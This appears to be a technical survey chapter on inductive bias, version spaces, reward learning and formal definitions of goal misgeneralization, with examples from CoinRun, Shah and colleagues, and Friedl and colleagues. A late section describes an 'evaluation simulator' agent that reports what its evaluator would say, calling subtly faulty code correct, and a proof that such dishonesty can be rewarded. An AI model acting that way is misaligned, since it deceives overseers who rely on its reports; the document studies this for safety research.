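A bias can be a preference, such as choosing the shortest rule that fits, which breaks the tie but leaves all 32 rules in the version space. It can also be a restriction on the class of rules, which changes the version space.

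### What a restriction removes

Suppose the learner uses conjunctions and cannot represent place. After the first two examples, a yellow round object with a reward and a grey square one without, only "yellow", "round" and "yellow and round" remain. A learner that can represent place still has seven conjunctions, including "right". Objects that differ only in place look the same to the restricted learner, so its remaining rules all predict a reward for the yellow round object on the left and none for the grey square one on the right. Its region of disagreement therefore contains four kinds of object instead of six.

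If place is irrelevant, the restriction means the learner needs one fewer example. If the intended rule is "right", the yellow round object on the left earns no reward, even though the first object has the same description and did earn one. No rule about colour and shape fits both labels, so the version space is empty and the learner can tell that something is wrong.

Sometimes the learner gets no such warning. Suppose the intended rule is "yellow or round", which no conjunction expresses. When the teacher labels a yellow square positive, "yellow" is the only conjunction left. The learner appears to have identified the target, but it rejects grey round objects, which the intended rule accepts. Checking the new case twice gives the same wrong answer, because no conjunction fits if the grey round object is positive. If the learner had considered all 16 rules about colour and shape, both "yellow"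 and "yellow or round" would have survived, and it could have detected that they disagree about grey round objects.

Assigning probabilities to the objectives does not solve this problem. Suppose a robot considers only two objectives, and a person pushes its arm. The push had a probability of 0.001 under one objective and 0.00001 under the other, so neither explains it well. But if the robot started out equally confident in both, Bayes' rule now gives the first a probability of 99%, because the two probabilities have to add up to 1. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) argues that methods that track uncertainty over objectives generally have this weakness, because they compare hypotheses with one another without checking whether any is correct. It proposes that the robot also estimate how well its whole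 class of objectives explains what the person does.

### Reward tables, features and networks

The same trade-off applies to numerical rewards. Suppose the learner receives exact rewards for three of the coloured objects: 1 for the yellow round one on the right, 0 for the grey square on the left, and then 1 for the yellow square on the right. Each feature is 1 if the object has that property and 0 otherwise.

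| Form of the reward function | Free numbers | Undetermined after two rewards | Undetermined after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for each kind of object | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Linear in "yellow", "round" and "right" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear in "yellow" and "round" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear in "yellow", "round" and "yellow and round" | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A table with one number per object, or per state in a longer task, does not generalise to objects or states outside the training data. Each of the five unseen objects could have any value, which is the numerical version of the 16–16 tie.

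The linear model with two features has a single solution, which gives "yellow" a weight of 1 and "round" a weight of 0. If the designer wanted a reward of 1 for anything yellow or round, this solution incorrectly gives grey round objects a reward of 0. The last model in the table can represent the designer's reward, with weights of 1, 1 and −1, but then three rewards no longer determine the reward for a grey round object.

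The learner still depends on the feature list when it uses a more powerful function of the same features. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, whether it combines them linearly or with a neural network. A network that receives only colour and shape can represent "yellow or round", but it gives the same reward to two objects that differ only in place.

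Designers often avoid choosing features by giving a network the raw state, such as the positions of a robot's joints and the objects around it. The hypothesis class is then implicit, and many reward functions in it fit the data. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person demonstrates how to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. The robot could infer that the person wants the cup away from the laptop, wants it upright, or likes curved paths.

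A large enough network can approximate almost any function of its inputs, but it can still generalise because its architecture and training provide the bias that Mitchell argued generalisation requires. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, measured this bias with *k-parity*, a rule on strings of d bits. Half of the positions are relevant, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The learner has to work out which positions are relevant.

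With d = 16 there are 65,536 possible strings. At least 2^57,536 rules fit the labels for 8,000 of them, and for any unseen string, half of these rules give one label and half give the other. Yet a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a stack of fully connected layers, and a small Transformer, the architecture of most language models, both labelled new strings perfectly after training on 8,000 examples. If the only possible rules were the 12,870 parities on half of the 16 positions, each example would eliminate about half of the wrong ones, and 20 examples would usually be enough. A network's effective bias lies between these extremes, but nobody can determine it by inspecting a list of rules.

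### When the designer and the agent describe situations differently

When a designer describes the training situations to work out which objectives fit, the description may omit properties that the agent can observe. Suppose the designer considers only colour and shape, and rewards the agent for yellow round objects and yellow squares but not for grey squares. The only conjunction that fits is "yellow", so the objective seems settled. But if all the yellow objects were on the right and all the grey ones on the left, three conjunctions fit for an agent that can also observe position: "yellow", "right" and "yellow and right".

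An agent may also be unable to observe a property that the designer cares about (*partial observability*). If its camera shows no colour, the first two training examples leave the objectives "round", "right" and "round and right". If the designer intends "yellow", all three are unintended, and more training cannot change that. An agent with a memory can sometimes recover a missing property, but only if an earlier observation revealed it.

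A person and an AI system may have different concepts even when they receive the same observations. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera images and LiDAR data (laser distance measurements) to a person. The person cannot interpret the LiDAR points, so the drone may have much better estimates of the shapes and distances of objects. A designer cannot list objectives in terms of quantities they cannot recognise in the data, so their version space may be missing objectives that the drone could represent.

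Feedback is similarly limited because it cannot depend directly on anything the developers do not observe. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, the wind gauge at a weather station jams and reads zero from then on. While the gauge worked, "state the gauge's reading" and "state how windy it is" gave the same answers. Developers who have only that gauge cannot reward one objective over the other. Readings from a second station would let them do so once the first gauge fails.

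### Which features are available to a network

A network can learn some features of its inputs more easily than others. Researchers call a feature more *available* if a network can extract and use it more easily, and more *predictive* if it matches the label in more of the examples.

Which features are available to a learner depends partly on its earlier training. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained networks to name artificial objects by shape while colour and texture varied independently of the name. They then showed each network a new object and three others, one matching it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. They treated the object whose activity in the network's last hidden layer was most similar to the new object's as the network's choice.

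When the inputs encoded shape, colour and texture in separate groups of 20 binary units, an untrained MLP chose the shape match 35% of the time, the colour match 33% and the texture match 32%. After training on three examples of each of four categories based on shape, it chose the shape match 80% of the time. A network that received images reached 75% shape matches with six examples of each of eight categories. Training on categories based on colour produced a preference for colour instead. So a network that has already learned some categories may treat a new ambiguous example as though only some of its properties mattered.

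The input format can have a similar effect without any training. When Feinman and Lake overlaid texture on the colours, even an untrained network favoured shape, so they put texture in a separate image channel.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which features a linear classifier could read from the internal activity of untrained image networks. In two architectures, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two of these features always went together, so either was enough to predict the label. After training, colour was much easier to read than shape, and shape was much easier to read than texture. In some layers, the harder-to-read feature of the pair was even harder to read than before training.

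A network can also rely more on an available feature than on one that fits the data better. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave an MLP 32 binary inputs that encoded two features. The label matched the difficult feature, which required a non-linear computation, in 90% of examples. The network still relied more on the easy feature when the label matched that feature in only 80% of examples.

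Paren's experiments show that availability also depends on the architecture and the amount of data. In one, five weak features each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth, strong feature always matched it. All were parities, and Paren made the strong one harder by giving it more bits. With 8,000 training examples, both the MLP and the Transformer fitted the data almost perfectly but had trouble using the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits. When each weak feature had only two bits, this trouble appeared at 14 bits. Drawing new examples throughout training generally improved the MLP's accuracy, but the Transformer often did worse.

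Across the experiments, the Transformers handled noisy labels better than the MLPs did, but complex features worse. The difference may not be due to architecture alone, because the Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation. Training time also mattered. With 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity, a Transformer performed at chance after 10,000 training steps but perfectly when Paren allowed up to 100,000.

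Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the effect of data by comparing learning to compression. The learner favors the rule that needs the fewest total bits, counting both the rule's description and the information needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a complex rule takes 200 bits and is always right. The shortcut needs another 0.47 bits per label on average, so the complex rule has the smaller total after about 405 examples. They found that networks followed the same sequence of features as an optimal compressor on a partly synthetic benchmark. But if a shortcut makes no mistakes in training, as in CoinRun, it needs no corrections, and more data of the same kind does not favor the complex rule.

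Looking inside a network can give a misleading picture of the features it has learned. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained an MLP to compute two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the easy feature split the points into two clusters and the hard one was barely visible. A designer who inspected only those directions could wrongly conclude that the network did not represent the hard feature.

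### Teaching features separately

Bobu and colleagues propose that people teach a robot the relevant features before it learns how to combine them into a reward. To teach a feature, a person gives *feature traces*, sequences of states in which the feature's value steadily decreases. For "close to the laptop", the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away.

Every pair of states in a trace gives a comparison, because the earlier state should have the higher value. A trace of 31 states, the average length in one experiment, gives 465 comparisons. A small network learns a function φ from these comparisons, using the same logistic formula that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents' choices. The method also trains φ to give all starting states similar values to each other, and to do the same for all final states. The robot then learns a weight for each feature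 from demonstrations or physical corrections.

The robot must also detect when a feature is missing. When a person pushes its arm, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the actual push was much larger, the person was probably trying to change something the robot does not represent, so it asks for traces of a new feature.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing. They compared it with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations, using the raw state and the known features. With 10 traces or demonstrations, the new method's rewards were closer to the true reward than the network's across the states the arm could reach, including states far from the training data. In a separate study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught features to a simulated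 arm. The features they taught were much more accurate than untrained ones, but when Bobu and colleagues built entire rewards from novices' features, the advantage over the standard method was less clear.

Teaching a feature is also a learning problem, and correlations can leave the feature ambiguous too. Bobu and colleagues had difficulty training on the arm's positions and orientations together because the two were spuriously correlated, so they gave each feature's network only one of them. This meant that a person again decided what the learner could represent.

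## When does pursuing the wrong objective count as goal misgeneralization?

A trained agent can fail in a new situation without pursuing any objective. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. In training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed this bot past the obstacles and kept losing reward, even though its observations included the losses.

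Only following the wrong bot counts as goal misgeneralization, because in that case the agent still navigated well but went to the wrong places. A definition has to specify what counts as competence and how badly the agent must perform under the intended objective.

### Four definitions

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a policy did in one episode. Under the "agent" explanation, the policy pursues some reward function R. Under the "device" explanation, it follows some rule d without a goal. Each explanation averages over its candidates with prior weights η:

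p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over all R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over all d.

A policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average there.

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid where each candidate reward function rewarded reaching one particular square. One policy walked to where the goal had been in training. Its negative log-probability (lower is better) was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which made it 99.99% likely to be an agent. Another policy had memorised one route and moved randomly everywhere else. It scored 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, which made it only 7% likely to be an agent. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in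 larger environments.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using probabilities. They call a model *capable* of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, for example with a prompt or a little more training. Its behaviour is *consistent with the goal* of doing a task if it does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

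This definition also covers systems that learn without rewards. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating an expression with two unknown variables, whose values the model had to ask for. It then correctly evaluated expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It could do the arithmetic, and its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

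Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, state a definition in terms of best policies. Let R be the intended reward function, and write π^R for a policy that maximises it. A policy π misgeneralizes if there is another reward function R′ such that

- in the training environments, π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R;
- in the new environments, π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ is not close to π^R.

In their definition, Friedl and colleagues call an objective a utility function and write U for the one used in training. They treat an agent as a function that returns a policy for every distribution of situations, as though it were told how its surroundings had changed. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if it returns an optimal policy for each of them.

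1. *Goal-environment ambiguity*: training is ambiguous between U and another utility function Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution.
2. *Substantial divergence*: Ũ substantially diverges from U if, on some distribution, every policy that maximises Ũ is very suboptimal under U.
3. *Goal misgeneralization*: an agent misgeneralizes on new distributions if it is robustly capable under U in training and robustly capable under some other Ũ on the new distributions, but its policies there are very suboptimal under U.

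| Definition | Condition in training | Failure afterwards | Competence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | none stated formally | low reward | a goal explains the behaviour better than a rule without one |
| Shah and colleagues | none stated formally | not consistent with the intended goal | capable of the intended task and already good at another |
| Armstrong and colleagues | close to the best policy for R and R′ | far from the best policy for R | close to the best policy for R′ |
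| Friedl and colleagues | optimal under U | very suboptimal under U | optimal under Ũ |

Only Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If it weren't, they would call this a capability failure, even if the model competently did something else.

Requiring exact optimality excludes most real agents. The CoinRun agent sometimes died or got stuck even in training levels, so it does not meet a literal reading of Friedl and colleagues' definition. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) raises the same problem for its own measure and proposes also counting policies that are close to optimal. Armstrong and colleagues use the sign ≈, which allows for such agents, but they do not specify how close two policies must be.

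### An incompetent policy and a constant reward

Suppose an agent does well in training and then presses buttons at random in new levels. Armstrong and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization if random behaviour is best under some reward function. A constant reward function meets this condition because it gives every policy the same return, which makes every agent "capable" under it. Friedl and colleagues' third definition has the same problem. If constant rewards are allowed, any sufficiently bad failure after successful training counts as goal misgeneralization.

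Friedl and colleagues' other two definitions both exclude the constant. Every policy is optimal under a constant, so training is ambiguous between it and U only if every policy is also optimal under U. A constant does not diverge substantially from U, because the policies that maximise it include the best policies for U. The third definition would exclude the constant too if its Ũ also had to diverge substantially from U on the new distributions.

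This repair also excludes every other objective that fits random behaviour. A policy that takes each action with positive probability is optimal for an objective only if all actions are equally good in every state the policy can reach. Every policy is then optimal for that objective, including the best ones for U, so the objective does not diverge from U.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) address this problem by treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it optimises a given utility function than by assuming all actions are equally likely. For each level of expected utility that some policy attains, they take the most random policy that attains it, then use whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actions.

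In their example, a mouse moves left or right, and cheese lies on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 if both directions are given equal probability. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

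Under a constant utility function, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy chooses actions uniformly. Using that policy to predict a system's actions is no better than guessing uniformly at random, so every system scores zero. A policy that acts uniformly at random also scores zero under every utility function.

Langosco and colleagues' grid test avoids the problem because none of its candidate reward functions was constant. Shah and colleagues' definition allows trivial goals, but their criteria for choosing examples exclude them by requiring the model to achieve a near-optimal score on some "non-trivial task".

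### A reward for doing whatever the policy does

Excluding the constant reward function is not enough when the incompetent policy is predictable. Suppose that in every new level the agent walks into the same kind of corner and stays there. We can write a reward function that gives 1 for the action this policy takes in each state and 0 for any other, which makes the policy the only optimal one. If this function equals the intended reward in training situations, it also passes the tests of ambiguity and substantial divergence. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the policy the maximum score under this function.

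With an unrestricted hypothesis class, every deterministic failure counts as competent pursuit of some objective. Calling a failure goal misgeneralization is therefore informative only if the class is restricted before the behaviour is examined. MacDermott and colleagues do this for unknown goals by specifying a family of utility functions and taking the best prediction of behaviour that any of them gives. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* proposes giving more weight to simpler reward functions, such as those that reward only a few states. It treats the zero reward as equivalent to having no goal, because every policy is optimal for it and picking an optimal policy at random is the same as picking any policy at random.

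Limiting the class of reward functions makes it an empirical question whether the agent in the corner is pursuing a goal. If the class contains one reward function for each square, as in Langosco and colleagues' grid, "reach this corner" is a candidate. It explains the behaviour well if the agent takes short routes to the corner from many starting points, and badly if the agent drifts around before getting stuck.

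Shah and colleagues provide a different safeguard by requiring that the agent be capable of the intended task. If nobody can quickly tune the agent to do that task in the new levels, its failure doesn't count as goal misgeneralization, even if another goal fits its behaviour. But they don't say how quick the tuning must be, and they call their definition of capability provisional.

### A policy that fits several objectives

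The CoinRun agent's behaviour in ordinary test levels fits both "go right" and "get to the wall". It still counts as goal misgeneralization, because Shah and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues, and Friedl and colleagues all require only that some other objective fits. Langosco and colleagues add up the support for all candidate objectives, and can also calculate how probable each one is given the behaviour. Because more than one objective can fit, knowing that an agent has misgeneralized is not enough to predict what it will do next.

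Sometimes an agent's behaviour lies between two natural descriptions. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent that received a reward of 1 for each apple, lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when shields were useless, and so collected fewer apples.

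A range of goals fit the training distribution, from "prefer shields when monsters are present" to "always prefer shields", and the tested agent fell somewhere in between. It gradually collected fewer shields, but still more than an agent trained on long episodes. Whether the tested agent counts as pursuing one objective depends on whether the class of objectives includes such intermediate goals.

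### What is "low reward" measured against?

Langosco and colleagues require low reward in the new environment but set no threshold. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, their agent reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, although a policy that ignored the coin and randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right reached it in 55.50%. The trained agent may owe the difference to avoiding monsters and lava. Armstrong and colleagues also observed it jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it.

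Friedl and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do when they define distinguishing levels. The two conditions differ when a proxy has several optimal policies. For the mouse with the corner proxy, a level is distinguishing if even one proxy-optimal policy stays in the corner. But the proxy rewards only the first visit, so visiting the corner and then going to the cheese is also optimal for it. If the detour doubles a 20-step route, the return for reaching the cheese falls only from about 0.98 to 0.96. Substantial divergence requires every proxy-optimal policy to be very suboptimal, so that level doesn't have it.

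Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to using the best possible return as the only reference, because an agent can fall far short of it and still be useful. They also reject the worst possible return, which only a capable and malicious agent would produce. They propose two other reference values:

- The *baseline value* V₀ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent.
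- The *orthogonal value* V⊥ is the expected return when the sequence of states is unrelated to what people want. Formally, the sequence comes from the distribution with the shortest description and is independent of the designer's reward function.

For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

At η = 1, the agent has destroyed all the value the baseline had over an arbitrary state of the world. A robot that knocks over a vase has performed below the baseline, but this is catastrophic only if η is tiny.

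In one example, the state of the world is a position on a 48 by 48 grid. Rewards are high near one square and low near another, and people have moved the state towards the good square and continue to do so. The baseline value is about 7.8, the orthogonal value is 0, and no return can exceed 10. An agent that earns 8.5 may be suboptimal but is better than no agent. An agent that earns 6 does harm, and its performance is η-catastrophic for η up to 0.23. A return of 3.9 or below is at least 0.5-catastrophic.

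Cases of goal misgeneralization can fall above or below these baselines. In CoinRun, the coin is never reached without an agent, so an agent that reaches it 59% of the time is above the baseline. The agent that followed the wrong bot was below the baseline, because it earned a large negative reward where doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. The definition of catastrophic performance depends only on the return, so it also covers agents that pursue no goal. Its values are expectations over what the designer does not yet know, so it applies to a way of designing agents, not a single run.

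*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that some goal misgeneralization may arise and escape detection, but argues that no known example comes close to the degree that arguments for catastrophe require, and that many of the known examples depend on very simple systems. It adds that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. The mazes and platform games support the point about degree. The ability to explain the mistake is weaker evidence, because Shah and colleagues' definition already assumes that the model could do the intended task and does something else.

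### Why an ambiguous environment permits misgeneralization

Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma that connects the version space to goal misgeneralization. Suppose a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable in training. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof constructs such an agent:

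1. Take an agent that is optimal under Ũ on every distribution, including those outside training.
2. Because of the ambiguity, its policies are also optimal under U on every training distribution. It earns full reward, so the strategy may output it.
3. Because of the divergence, there is a distribution on which every policy that maximises Ũ is very suboptimal under U. It can't be a training distribution, since the optimal policies are the same there.
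4. On that distribution, the agent is optimal under Ũ and very suboptimal under U, so it misgeneralizes.

Step 2 uses only the half of the ambiguity condition that requires any policy optimal under Ũ in training to be optimal under U. The lemma therefore also covers a proxy under which only some of the intended objective's best policies are optimal, such as "reach the coin by the upper route" when two routes are equally good. A constant utility function does not satisfy even this half of the condition.

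### An agent that predicts its evaluator

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to systems that answer questions, such as the weather reporter. An answer is honest if the agent considers it the most probable one, so an honest answer can be false. Developers cannot directly observe what an agent believes, so they reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true.

Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and every label in the training data is right. The objectives "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" then have the same optimal policies in training, but they diverge on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to detect. An agent pursuing the second objective, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*, calls such code correct even if it has detected the fault. By the lemma, a strategy that may output any capable agent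 may output an evaluation simulator.

The divergence can be substantial even if the evaluator is rarely wrong. If the engineer misses one fault in a thousand pieces of code, an evaluation simulator loses only 0.001 per question on average. But substantial divergence requires a large loss on just one distribution, and the simulator is wrong every time on a distribution made up only of those missed faults.

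The result is stronger if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, if the engineer always approves a certain faulty construction, the agent earns the reward by answering "correct". Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent is then dishonest. This is not goal misgeneralization in the usual sense, because the feedback was wrong and the agent does what training rewarded.

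Unpredictable mistakes may do less harm. If the engineer mislabels a random 10% of the code, the true answer still matches the label 90% of the time and the false one only 10%, so the honest answer remains the best choice.

### What the lemma assumes about training

Goal misgeneralization is possible if a proxy is in the version space, but whether it occurs depends on which agent training produces. To connect the two, Friedl and colleagues assume that the strategy is *indifferent* between the capable agents. They define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either.

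The lemma gives no lower bound on the probability of misgeneralization and does not even show that it is above zero. Among the rules for the coloured objects, "yellow", "round" and "right" all fit the first two examples. If "round" is the intended rule, one algorithm might return "right" half the time, another once in a million runs, and a third never, although its developers cannot prove that it never will. All three are indifferent under the definition, and the lemma's conclusion is the same for each.

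The lemma doesn't apply if the developers know that an algorithm always returns "round". Such an algorithm might still learn only from behaviour and prefer "round" because of its inductive bias. Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers only indifferent strategies, although their abstract states the impossibility result for every strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a strategy whose bias reliably favours honest agents, but it doesn't show that one exists either.

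Friedl and colleagues describe a strategy that is not indifferent between agents because it keeps training until the agent reaches a capability threshold. This strategy rejects weak agents, but it can't separate an honest agent from an evaluation simulator if the test uses only training distributions, because both reach the threshold. To separate them, a strategy needs either a preference between agents with equal scores or new situations that remove the ambiguity. Minimax regret uses new situations when its adversary can choose levels that distinguish the agents.

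*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) has the same limit. It shows that catastrophic outcomes remain possible under a wide class of alignment tests, even in toy models where researchers can enforce strong guarantees. The paper notes that calculating the probability of these outcomes would require a prior distribution over the proxy objectives, and suggests one that favours simple functions.

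## In which new situations do the remaining objectives disagree?

The designer doesn't know which member of the version space is the intended objective, so any situation where two members call for different behaviour is a potential problem. For a version space V of rules, the region of disagreement is

DIS(V) = { x : some h and h′ in V have h(x) ≠ h′(x) }.

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) calls the set of inputs on which members of the version space disagree the "region of uncertainty" and uses it to decide which examples to label. In its method, *selective sampling*, a learner draws unlabelled inputs and asks a teacher to label only those inside the region. Each label eliminates at least one member of the version space, while labelling an input outside the region would eliminate none because all the members already give it the same label.

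Suppose each rule marks the numbers from some threshold up to 1 as positive and those below it as negative. If the largest negative example is 0.62 and the smallest positive one is 0.70, the region of disagreement is the gap between them. A random number between 0 and 1 falls in the gap 8% of the time. If a learner always queries the midpoint of the gap, each answer halves it, so after ten queries the gap is narrower than 0.0001.

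If the class contains the true rule, a consistent rule can be wrong only in the region where consistent rules disagree. The error of any consistent rule is therefore at most the probability of that region.

A single trained network isn't enough to find the region of disagreement. Cohn and colleagues considered treating a network as uncertain wherever its output lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but this measures the uncertainty of one setting of the parameters, while the region depends on the differences between all the settings that fit. In one of their examples, the positive inputs form two separate areas, and the first random sample missed one of them. The network became "overly confident" there, and ten rounds of questions included none about that area. Cohn and colleagues proposed keeping two networks instead, one for a most specific consistent rule and one for a most general rule.

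### The disagreement coefficient

Rules that are each nearly right can still disagree about many inputs. The *disagreement coefficient* measures how many. According to *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008), Hanneke introduced it in 2007 to work out how many labels an active learner needs. Let the distance between two rules be the probability that they disagree on a random input, and let B(h, r) be the set of rules within distance r of h. The coefficient is

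θ_h = the supremum over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(h, r))) / r,

where the supremum is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. If every remaining rule is within r of the true rule h, the region of disagreement has probability at most θ_h r.

For thresholds on the unit interval with uniformly distributed inputs, the distance between two rules is the distance between their thresholds. The rules within r of a threshold t have thresholds from t − r to t + r, and they disagree only about inputs in that range. The range has length 2r, or less if an end of the unit interval cuts it short, so the ratio is at most 2 and θ = 2. If all the remaining thresholds have error below 1%, they disagree about at most 2% of inputs.

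The disagreement coefficient can be much larger for intervals, as *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) shows. Suppose the true rule marks an interval of width 0.01 as positive. A rule that marks a different interval of the same width disagrees with it on at most 2% of inputs. But that interval could be anywhere, so for every input, at least one such rule disagrees with the true rule. The same holds for very narrow intervals, which disagree with the true rule on just over 1% of inputs, so the coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses a version of the coefficient that counts inputs in a finite dataset, and notes that a small value suggests an active learner can shrink the version space efficiently.

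The coefficient measures both the distance and the region under a single distribution. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are at distance zero under CoinRun's training distribution, but they disagree in nearly every test level. To handle this change in distribution, a learner needs a rule it can apply to each input.

### Answering only when every rule agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a learner that may decline to answer. Under the *consistent selective strategy*, the learner answers only if all the rules in the version space give the input the same label. The learner can test this by adding the input to the training data with each label in turn and checking whether any rule still fits.

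After the third coloured object, the remaining conjunctions were "yellow", "round" and "yellow and round". All three predict no reward for a grey square on the right, so the learner predicts no reward too, although it has never seen such an object. It makes no prediction for yellow squares or grey round objects, because the conjunctions disagree about them.

If the class contains the true rule and the labels are correct, these answers are always right, because the true rule is one of those that agree. This reasoning applies to each input separately and doesn't depend on how likely the input is, so it still holds if the inputs come from a different distribution or an adversary chooses them.

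How often the learner answers depends on the distribution. If it encounters only yellow squares and grey round objects after training, it never answers. No other strategy with the same guarantee can answer more often, because it would have to label an input on which two consistent rules disagree. Either rule could be the true one given the same training data, so the strategy would sometimes give a wrong answer.

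For new inputs from the training distribution, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner answers at least a share

1 − (1/m)(ln 2 × min(|H|, |X|) + ln(1/δ))

of them, where m is the number of training examples and |X| the number of possible inputs. For the 28 conjunctions, the eight kinds of object and δ = 0.05, 100 examples guarantee answers on 91% of inputs.

This bound on answers contains the size of the class, while the earlier bound on error contains only its logarithm. With CoinRun's 100,000 training levels, the error bound covered a class of about 10⁴² objectives, but the bound on answers guarantees nothing once the class and the number of possible levels both exceed about 144,000.

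A class of objectives with rare exceptions shows why. Suppose H contains "reach the coin in every level" and, for each possible level, an objective that requires reaching the coin in every level except that one. Each training level eliminates the objective that makes an exception for it. The others remain, so at least two of them disagree about each level outside the training data. Each wrong objective is wrong in only one level, yet the learner can answer only in levels it has already seen. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class of this kind to prove that their bound is nearly the best possible.

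For infinite classes, the share of inputs the learner answers can be zero even when the distribution does not change. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the rules are straight lines that divide a plane, and all the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. Because the arcs are curved, a line can separate any unseen point from the training points on its arc and still fit all the labels. The learner therefore never answers on a new input, however many examples it has. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that the share answered approaches one as examples accumulate if the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

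Unanimous answers can be wrong if the class omits the true rule, as happened when the intended rule was "yellow or round" and the learner considered only conjunctions. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption that some rule fits perfectly. Under a technical condition on the class, a learner can match the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers, though that rule may itself be wrong. The share of inputs it rejects scales with the disagreement coefficient and shrinks as the data grow.

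### Allowing a few errors on arbitrary inputs

Unanimity is a strict requirement because a single rule that disagrees with the others can prevent an answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) relaxes it by letting the learner see the unlabeled new inputs before it decides which to reject. The learner is then allowed a small share of errors, even if the new inputs come from any distribution at all.

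Suppose the true rule marks some interval on a line as positive, and every training example is negative. The interval must lie in a gap between training examples, but the learner can't tell which one. If it has to be certain, it must abstain on every new input in a gap. If it can tolerate k errors, it abstains only on inputs in gaps that contain more than k new inputs, and answers "negative" everywhere else. The true interval is in one gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes.

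Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes:

1. Train a rule h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs, counting only inputs the learner has not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and repeat until no such rule exists.

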